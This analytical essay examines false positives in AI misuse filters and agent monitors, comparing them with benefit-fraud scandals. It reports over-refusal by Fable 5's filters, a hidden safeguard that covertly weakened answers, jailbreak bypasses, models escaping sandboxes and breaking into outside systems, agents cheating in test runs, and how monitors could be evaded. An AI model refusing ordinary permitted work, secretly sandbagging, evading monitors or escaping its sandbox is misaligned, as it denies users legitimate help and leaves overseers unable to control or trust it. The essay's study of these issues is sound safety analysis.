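Anthropic's newer filters missed fewer attacks and also blocked fewer harmless requests, whereas moving a threshold only reduces one of these errors by increasing the other. The table shows how four systems performed when paid testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability is a method that worked on at least six of the questions.

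| System | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.073% | 19 | 100 |
| Answers read in context | 0.038% | 9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 9 | 28 |
| Two stages, cheapest first check | 0.050% | 5 | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability but no method that worked on all eight questions.

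Anthropic's summary compares the final system's 0.05% with the original 0.38% and reports an 87% drop in refusals. In the table, however, the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, which suggests that refusals fell by about a third.

One vulnerability is also too few to prove that the final system is stronger. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four in that many attempts, but by luck alone they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is better for the three newer systems combined. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, where the old rate would have produced about 19. However, the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds. With a lot of effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the programme also found methods that worked on every question against the first two-stage version.

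The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system flagged, so the false positive rate was probably slightly lower. We can't tell from this figure what share of the flags were wrong. If hardly anyone asks Claude how to make weapons, most of the 500 refusals per million requests could still have been mistakes.

Disguising requests has drawbacks for these attackers, as it does for spammers. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the methods that had beaten the older system, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other, so an attacker who got past the filter would have received worse answers. Attacks also inconvenience honest customers slightly. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises them to avoid writing requests in ways that resemble a jailbreak, a precaution they would not need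 if nobody attacked the system.

### A wide safety margin

Few people need to discuss nerve agents at work, so a filter for weapons questions can be strict without blocking many honest users. Fable 5 also needed filters for software security and biology, which honest people ask about every day. When Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, it warned that Fable's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and that its capabilities in biology could help someone design a dangerous virus.

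The company therefore gave the filters a wide safety margin, deliberately blocking requests that were probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called this margin much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. It covered most of biology and chemistry. A gatekeeper should behave this way if it considers missing a harmful request vastly worse than blocking a benign one.

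Most flagged requests led to a fallback, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the weapons filter, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each equally likely to set off the filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

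The average also doesn't show how unevenly the filters affected people. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the results of independent testers. One tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer the flagged questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The filters had therefore flagged more than a third of the questions on a harmless exam. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

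With fallbacks on, a student revising for that exam would hardly have noticed the filters, because Opus 4.8 could answer most of the questions. Switching to Opus 4.8 mattered more in long tasks. In a test called Agents' Last Exam, the filters interrupted about 35% of the tasks, sometimes halfway through. The pass rate was 17.6% on the interrupted tasks and 22.8% on those Fable 5 completed alone, although the interrupted tasks may have been harder.

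Customers complained within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that the model was refusing harmless questions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on detecting and responding to attacks to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Other security experts warned instead that the filters might be too weak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

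### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that worked without notifying users. When someone asked for help developing advanced AI models, or the systems used to train them, Fable would still answer but would be less helpful than it could be. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic said it added the safeguard because it did not want to speed up rival developers who were willing to break its terms of service.

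Many researchers objected, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, found the visible filters frustrating but consistent with what Anthropic had said about safety. He described the hidden safeguard as the damaging part in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

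Anthropic backed down within two days and replaced its hidden safeguard with visible fallbacks. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company now called choosing the hidden safeguard the wrong tradeoff, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new filter.

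This argument comes close to the hypothesis that attackers push gatekeepers to reject honest users. Telling users that the filter has blocked a request helps honest users, but it also helps attackers, who can reword the request until a version gets through. To stop this, the filter must also block similar requests, many of which come from honest people.

But a hidden filter's mistakes are worse for the people they affect. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer would not know to complain or try another model, and might rely on the answer. No one outside Anthropic could have checked that such mistakes were rare. The visible version also turned out to be more precise than the argument implied, at least on this narrow subject. By September, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates.

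### One reported bypass

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable's filters. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users lost access for almost three weeks because of one known bypass.

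Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It said the researchers had got into the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities behind it. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although outsiders could check the repeat tests on other companies' models.

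Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter to stop the technique. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how much more often.

This is the clearest example in the Fable record of a bypass leading to more wrongful rejections, but it is an unusual one. The people who found the bypass were researchers rather than criminals, and Anthropic said the filter had missed almost nothing of value to an attacker. The company needed to get its model back on the market, and working with the government on a stricter filter helped it do that. Officials' reaction to the attack harmed honest programmers more than the attack itself did.

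Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, so that companies and governments would not treat a minor one as an emergency. In Anthropic's published draft, the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

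The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. The draft gives the example of a model that reveals Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the rating would be zero. By this reasoning, a company can safely loosen a filter when other tools catch up with its model, even if the filter has not improved.

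### From August to November

The filters then became less strict in three steps.

| Update | Cybersecurity blocks | Biology blocks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | – | 85% fewer | Fable 5 at launch |
| September (Fable 5.1) | 60% fewer | – | Fable 5's previous filter |
| November (Fable 5.2) | 60% fewer | 40% fewer | Fable 5.1 |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should see far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the change helped patients much more than drug developers.

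Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributed part of the September drop in blocks to a rule change that let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. As with Meta's looser content rules, such a change reduces blocks even if detection is no better. The company did not say how much of the 60% drop came from this change.

Detection probably improved as well. Anthropic said in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, yet the filters produced fewer false positives than they had at Fable 5's launch. They were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's filters.

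Commercial pressure may have led the company to act sooner. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards just as robust.

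Multiplying the reductions suggests that biology blocks fell to about 9% of their launch level, and cybersecurity blocks to about 16% of their level before September. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. But the July filter would have had to increase cybersecurity blocks more than sixfold for them to still be above their launch level in November.

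### Charging for blocked requests

By September, Anthropic was also charging customers for some requests that the filters blocked before the model had written anything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for requests blocked over biology, AI development or attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, where it measures few false positives, but not for those blocked over cybersecurity.

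A charge per attempt falls mostly on people who make many attempts. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. Someone who made 198,000 attempts, as many as the weapons filter's testers made, would pay about $4,000. That might put off an amateur, but a state weapons programme could easily afford it. An honest user usually loses a few cents, or a dollar or two if the request includes long documents, and pays separately for the weaker model's answer. The filters also check files and search results, so a user can pay for a block triggered by someone else's text.

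The low false positive rate for biology may depend on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. The company describes a false positive as a block on something the filter is not supposed to stop. Since the filter is supposed to stop most virology, blocking an honest virologist's request would count as correct, even though the virologist would bear the consequences.

Google may have made a similar change. In *Issue*, a complaint on Google's forum, a developer says that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts free of charge, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro adds a hidden safety instruction and writes a refusal, and Google bills the user for all of it. This is one customer's account, and Google has not confirmed it.

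### A ratchet, a launch cost or a permanent limit?

If attackers were steadily forcing the filters to tighten, the filters would get stricter after each bypass. July fits this pattern, but August, September and November do not. Anthropic set the wide margin for the strict launch because it expected attackers to try hard, and no wave of real attacks had come before then.

Most of the record fits the company's explanation that strict filters were a temporary consequence of releasing the model early. At launch, the company said the filters were stricter than ideal and that it would refine them, and it did. For biology, this took about two months. However, overly strict filters may return with every more capable model. Fable 5.1 needed a wider margin than Fable 5, and if models improve faster than filters, a new launch could undo the progress made since the last one.

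The blocks that remain are harder to remove because many requests are dual-use, meaning they serve good and bad purposes equally well. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester may send Fable the same request as a criminal. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft that the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. The text of the request contains neither fact, just as an annual wage total did not show Robodebt when people had earned their money. Training on the text cannot supply this information, although programmes that verify users might.

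Biology has the same difficulty. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research. It cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programmes, but described no case of such a state using Claude. Honest biologists therefore lose access because an attacker could imitate them, even if none has yet done so.

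The main defence of the strict launch is that the alternative was a later launch. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, added that nobody had to use Fable, because Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. By that standard, a biologist whose question went to Opus was no worse off than before the launch. Tina Pearson, by contrast, lost money she already had when HMRC stopped her Child Benefit.

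This is a good answer to most complaints about the visible filters in June. It is weaker for the later charges and for July, when programmers who already relied on Fable found it blocking more of their ordinary work. It did not cover the hidden safeguard at all, since people cannot switch to Opus if they do not know that a safeguard is limiting Fable. It is at least credible that Anthropic would otherwise have withheld the model, since in April it had released an earlier model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.

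## Do the lessons of the benefit scandals hold for monitors of AI agents?

Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 mostly check what people ask a model to do, but companies also check what AI agents do on people's behalf. An AI agent is a model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent monitor is an AI system that checks those actions and can block them or alert a person.

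The benefit scandals are a poor guide to the harm done by an agent monitor's mistakes, because a wrongful block usually delays the agent's user only a little, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS left people with debts they did not owe. The scandals are a better guide to what happens when cheating is rare, when reviewers are overloaded and when nobody answers a flag.

### How an agent monitor works

Some monitors read the transcript after a task is finished, so they can alert someone to an action but cannot prevent it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used one to find cases where models had cheated in its tests. Other monitors check each action before it happens.

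Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that makes these decisions instead. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the user's project, which are easy to review later. As in Anthropic's misuse filters, a classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same evidence and can overturn the flag.

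When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

Most of the dangerous actions Anthropic had recorded came from agents that went too far in trying to help. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). If the agent tried to delete the versions on a shared server, the classifier should stop it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

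OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, which works with its programming agent, Codex. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but a second agent must approve anything that reaches outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. The second agent reviewed 720 of them and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas under the old system it would have stopped 720 times.

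### Published error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. OpenAI tested Auto-review on real requests that users had approved and on artificial cases of overstepping.

| Monitor | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
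| Auto mode, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | 0.9% of those reviewed | 9.7% | – |

The second stage of auto mode removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks but more than doubled the misses. It rechecks only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can clear those actions but cannot catch any that the first stage missed.

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, and each has weaknesses. Anthropic's 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI counted an action as acceptable if a user had approved it, but users approve almost everything, so some of the denials counted in its 0.9% may have been correct.

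In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Robodebt had a similar gap in its evidence because it relied on annual wage totals. An agent can get the missing evidence by asking its user, although too many questions would defeat the monitor's purpose.

In another design, a classifier decides in advance which permissions an agent needs for a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two such classifiers. One, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks. The other, based on the older and smaller model RoBERTa-large, did so in 21% of tasks but was better at withholding unnecessary permissions. The paper favors RoBERTa-large for systems that only observe an agent, where a wrong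 denial does not stop work.

### Small error rates add up over a long task

Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and checks 200 of them during a task. If its errors are independent, the chance of no wrongful blocks is 0.996^200, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one is about 55%. With only the first stage of auto mode, there would be 17 wrongful blocks on average.

A task with 200 actions usually involves fewer than 200 checks, because file reads and project edits skip the classifier. With 50 checks, the chance of a wrongful block falls to 18%. In OpenAI's sample, the second agent denied 0.07% of all actions. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would have a 13% chance of at least one denial, whether correct or not, and a 6% chance of stopping to ask the user.

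Evidence from customers also suggests that 55% is too high for a typical session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, reports that the software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Even if all those blocks were mistakes, a 0.4% error rate would produce that 10% with only 26 independent checks per session.

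However, errors are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier wrongly treats an authorised action as unauthorised, it may block every attempt at that action. If errors were independent, only about one task in 80,000 would have three wrongful blocks in a row during 200 checks. An agent that reaches the limit is therefore probably either persisting with something dangerous or being wrongly blocked for the same reason each time. Most users would then notice few wrongful blocks, but the monitor would stop a few users' tasks altogether.

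Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to catch a dangerous agent. If an agent needs three dangerous actions to cause harm, and the monitor has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, it will miss all three only 0.5% of the time. But misses can cluster too, since one mistake about whether the user consented could lead the monitor to allow all three.

### Better-behaved agents make flags less reliable

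When a monitor judges whole tasks, the share of its flags that are wrong depends heavily on how often agents cheat, just as it depended on how common fraud was for the agency with a million claims. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes results from its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026 the tracker listed cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both leading models. The table applies these rates to 10,000 runs, with a hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of cheating and flags 1% of honest runs.

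| | 0.8% of runs involve cheating | 8% of runs involve cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs flagged | 72 | 720 |
| Cheating runs missed | 8 | 80 |
| Honest runs flagged | 99 | 92 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 58% | 11% |

The monitor flags about the same number of honest runs for both models. A company that switched from the second model to the first would have far fewer undetected cheats, but its reviewers would start to see mostly false alarms.

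Agents may cheat more or less often in ordinary use than in the test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. If agents cheated in ordinary work only a tenth as often as Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2 Astra, 93% of the flags would be wrong.

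A more capable agent could cheat less often but cause more damage when it does, and these two changes push the best threshold in opposite directions.

Telling a monitor how bad each mistake is may not set the threshold correctly. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI systems that review computer code. When the reviewers were told that approving a faulty change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, their estimates of the risk shifted by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, even though the code, and therefore the real risk, had not changed.

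With that penalty, the reviewers' decisions were worse than rejecting everything. They must have approved more than one faulty change for every ten good ones, so they were still too lenient. Results improved when the researchers asked the reviewers to estimate the risk, without mentioning the penalty, and had ordinary software apply the threshold. A gatekeeper can also audit this arrangement more easily, because it can tell whether a mistake came from the estimate or the threshold.

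### Alarm fatigue

People who see many harmless alerts tend to stop reading them, which is called alarm fatigue. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them programming work without saying what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after at least 50 requests.

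The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The experiment also didn't compare wrongful blocks, which a person who approves everything never makes. But ordinary users do seem to approve commands out of habit. They reject only 3% of requests to run a command, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude proposes.

Monitors can reduce this fatigue by leaving fewer decisions to people. In OpenAI's sample, interruptions fell from 720 to three. But people still have to review what monitors flag, and they can be overloaded too.

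Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the company's training environments, which set tasks for its models and reward success. Automated monitors flagged environments that might reward cheating, and staff had to judge every flag. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It did not say whether fatigue was the reason.

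Overload had a different effect on benefit claimants. If nobody at a benefits agency got round to an honest parent's objection, the payment remained stopped, and the parent suffered. A monitor that only sends alerts doesn't stop the agent, so dangerous actions go through when reviewers are too tired to respond.

### Stopping work until somebody clears it

OpenAI and Anthropic made their monitoring stricter after several serious incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic's models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection.

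OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that examines a model's internal activity while the model writes and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

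Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called OpenAI's pause automatic, but OpenAI describes it as carried out by people. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, Anthropic's new classifier automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Neither company published a false positive rate for its new system.

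Under OpenAI's rule, an unresolved flag is grounds for stopping a run, much as a missing reply was grounds for a debt under Robodebt. The consequences are very different, because OpenAI can restart a paused run and itself bears the cost of the delay. Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI therefore has financial reasons to avoid needless pauses, whereas Robodebt's savings depended on finding debts.

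The companies also stopped work that no monitor had flagged. OpenAI suspended a class of research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided one by one which could resume. The Dutch benefits department had similarly stopped payments to whole groups of parents before examining each case. Waiting several weeks for permission delays a research team, but the Dutch parents lost money they needed to live on.

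These incidents do not show agents learning to fool a monitor. Anthropic said it had relied largely on the test environment's setup for protection and had usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its models got through where there was little checking, as the Dutch fraudsters did with their fake addresses. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed sandbox, but escaping a sandbox is different from looking harmless to a monitor.

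### Agents and benefit claimants compared

| | Benefit systems | Agent monitors | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses from a wrongful block? | The claimant loses income | The user usually loses time | Mostly not |
| Can the work or payment resume? | Often after weeks or years | Often at once, by another route | Mostly not |
| Who has to prove the case? | Often the claimant | Often the user or the team running the agent | Yes |
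| Can anyone count the errors? | Not among people who give up | Yes, but labels can be wrong | Partly |
| Does the screened party adapt? | Little sign of it in the main scandals | Possible through training, retries and users | Untested |

Anthropic says that an agent typically has to retry only once after a wrongful block, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. That figure includes correct denials, so it does not measure how often honest work continues after a wrongful one.

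Wrong blocks do more harm when nobody is available to help. When Claude Code runs without a way to ask the user, it ends the process after three blocks in a row. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. Three wrong blocks in a row at 11 p.m. could have prevented most of that work.

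Users can often choose how strict the monitor is, so the same person benefits from a correct block and suffers from a wrongful one. This is less true when an employer sets the rules for its staff. The benefit scandals would be more relevant if agents did urgent work, such as filing an appeal before a deadline, for people who had no say in the monitor's settings.

**Burden of proof.** Auto mode treats everything an agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That is reasonable when the user is present and can answer in a few words. Claimants accused of fraud by MiDAS often had no chance to answer. An absent user can't answer either, although the monitor only stops the work and doesn't accuse anyone.

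An explanation cannot change some decisions. For example, auto mode never approves actions it classifies as leaking data, even if the user asks for them. The user can still run the command personally or switch to another mode, whereas parents in the Dutch scandal could not approve their own allowances.

Errors are easier to count in monitoring AI agents than in checking benefit claims. Agents leave detailed records, so a company can save a blocked action and check later whether it was dangerous. It can also insert dangerous actions on purpose and count how many the monitor misses. HMRC could do little of this with parents who never replied to its letters.

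But somebody still has to decide which actions were harmful. Anthropic's 52 examples came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any harm that nobody noticed. UK AISI checked its monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, and warned that its results were a lower bound. The Anthropic reviewers who wrongly dismissed flags would also have made its monitors seem less accurate than they were.

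An agent can respond to a block immediately, which makes it hard to tell an honest retry from an attempt to evade the block. Claude Code is told to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

Training could have a more lasting effect. If a monitor interrupts a model during training whenever it catches the model cheating, the model might learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to cheat. Every copy of the model would then share this habit, whereas human fraudsters have to learn tricks on their own or from each other. Anthropic said it had modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging evasion, but did not publish results showing whether this worked.

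One defence against manipulation does deprive auto mode of information that could clear an honest agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could contain misleading reassurances, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. So if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

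This looks like the start of the hypothesised mechanism, in which guarding against deception makes honest behaviour harder to recognise. However, Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped when it saw the extra material. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, came closer to a contest between attackers and a monitor. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish whether the changes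 also affected how often the classifier wrongly blocked honest users.

Some users have reacted to interruptions by weakening the checks. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of employees had allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can run almost any program.

If a company makes its agent monitor stricter, users may turn it off, and the monitor then no longer blocks dangerous actions or honest ones. Claimants can't do this to a benefits agency, which still controls every claim after it tightens its rules. Employers can prevent users from turning the monitor off by locking the setting, but this makes it harder for staff to escape a monitor that makes too many mistakes.

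## What protects honest users without letting attackers through?

Programmers can switch off an agent monitor that blocks too much of their work, but people who claim benefits or ask a filtered model about virology depend on protections that the system's operator chooses to offer or the law requires. Attackers can also exploit most of these protections.

### Random audits

An agency can measure how many of its rejections are wrong by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them. If auditors check 300 rejected people and find none who were honest, the true share of wrongful rejections is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the share were 1%, there would be only a 4.9% chance of finding no honest people in a sample that size. This holds whether the agency rejected 20,000 people or 2 million. If the auditors find 30 honest people, the true share is probably between 7% and 14%.

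The auditors have to follow up with people who don't reply. Suppose they can't reach 60 of the 300, and the other 240 are all cheats. Between 0% and 20% of the sample could then be honest, but an agency that counts everyone it can't reach as a cheat would report 0%.

Investigation sometimes can't show whether a rejection was correct. To learn whether the applicants it turns down would have repaid, a bank has to lend to a few of them at random. Random cases are also useful when a detector learns from its own decisions. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how the Dutch risk model adapted with experience, without meaningful human oversight, and produced a loop in which it flagged non-Dutch parents more often. Checking some parents at random would have given officials data that the model's earlier flags had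 not influenced.

Letting flagged cases through is dangerous when one miss can do great harm. If a misuse filter released 1% of the requests it flagged, an attacker who set it off 100,000 times would get about 1,000 answers. Such a filter should keep blocking every request it flags, and people should review a sample afterwards. Attackers can also corrupt an audit. If a rejected fraudster has convincing forged documents, the auditors will count the rejection as wrongful, which gives the agency a false reason to loosen its rules.

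### False positive budgets

A gatekeeper can set a limit in advance on the share of honest people it flags. If the agency with a million claims cut its false positive rate from 5% to a limit of 1%, its catch rate would fall from 90% to about 73%. It would flag 39,600 fewer honest people but let through about 1,700 more frauds. Someone at the agency still has to judge whether that trade is worthwhile, but setting a limit makes them do so before the next wave of fraud puts pressure on them.

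The budget shouldn't limit the share of flags that are wrong, as an IRS goal once did, because that limit allows more wrong flags as fraud grows. If half of all flags may be wrong, a filter that catches 10,000 frauds can flag 10,000 honest people and stay within the limit, and one that catches 100,000 frauds can flag 100,000.

Attackers can exploit a limit on false positives if the gatekeeper sets its threshold from recent traffic on the assumption that nearly all of it is honest. For example, if a filter always flags the most suspicious 1% of requests, an attacker can fill that 1% with crude decoys and get better-disguised requests through. The gatekeeper can avoid this by measuring its false positive rate on cases already known to be honest.

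### Milder responses to weaker evidence

A gatekeeper can also ask for a document or delay a decision before it refuses or punishes anyone. Under the rule from signal detection theory, a response is worthwhile when the expected harm from doing nothing exceeds the expected harm the response does to honest people. The table assumes that letting a cheat through does 100 units of harm and that each response would stop a cheat.

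| Response | Harm to an honest person | Worthwhile if the probability of cheating exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a document | 1 | 1% |
| Stop the payment | 50 | 33% |
| Impose a penalty | 1,000 | 91% |

An agency with a single threshold has to apply the same level of suspicion to all three. MiDAS went straight from a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire to a fraud penalty. Anthropic, by contrast, tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its rules. If it suspects a violation, it can warn users, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts.

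Delaying a freeze on payments also helps cheats. California froze the benefits of 600,000 honest workers, along with 500,000 other claims, many of them fraudulent. The state's legislative advisers proposed giving 30 days' notice before a freeze. If each claim paid $300 a week, that notice would have let the honest workers collect about $770 million, but it would also have sent up to $640 million to the other claims. A shorter deadline would have reduced that loss, but more honest people would have missed it.

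A graded system can also help attackers learn how close they are to the threshold. If a slightly suspicious request brings a warning and a very suspicious one brings a ban, an attacker with several accounts can use the warnings to estimate where bans begin.

### Burden of proof and payment during appeals

If the gatekeeper has to prove its case, an honest person who never sees its letter doesn't lose by default. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority did the opposite, suspending parents' benefits and then leaving them to prove they were entitled to them.

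Continuing to pay during an appeal protects people from losing income to a mistake the agency later corrects. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting them off. The case for continuing payments is strongest when many flags are wrong. HMRC later cleared most of the people whose Child Benefit it had suspended, so if it had kept paying during its enquiries, most of the money would have gone to people entitled to it.

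Continuing payments during an appeal is weakest against stolen identities, because a thief can appeal just to collect a few more payments and then disappear. An agency could reduce this risk by continuing payments to established recipients whose identity is not in doubt, while holding the first payment on a suspicious new claim. Honest people who lose an appeal may also have to repay everything they received while they waited. The Dutch system of paying first and checking later created large debts in a similar way.

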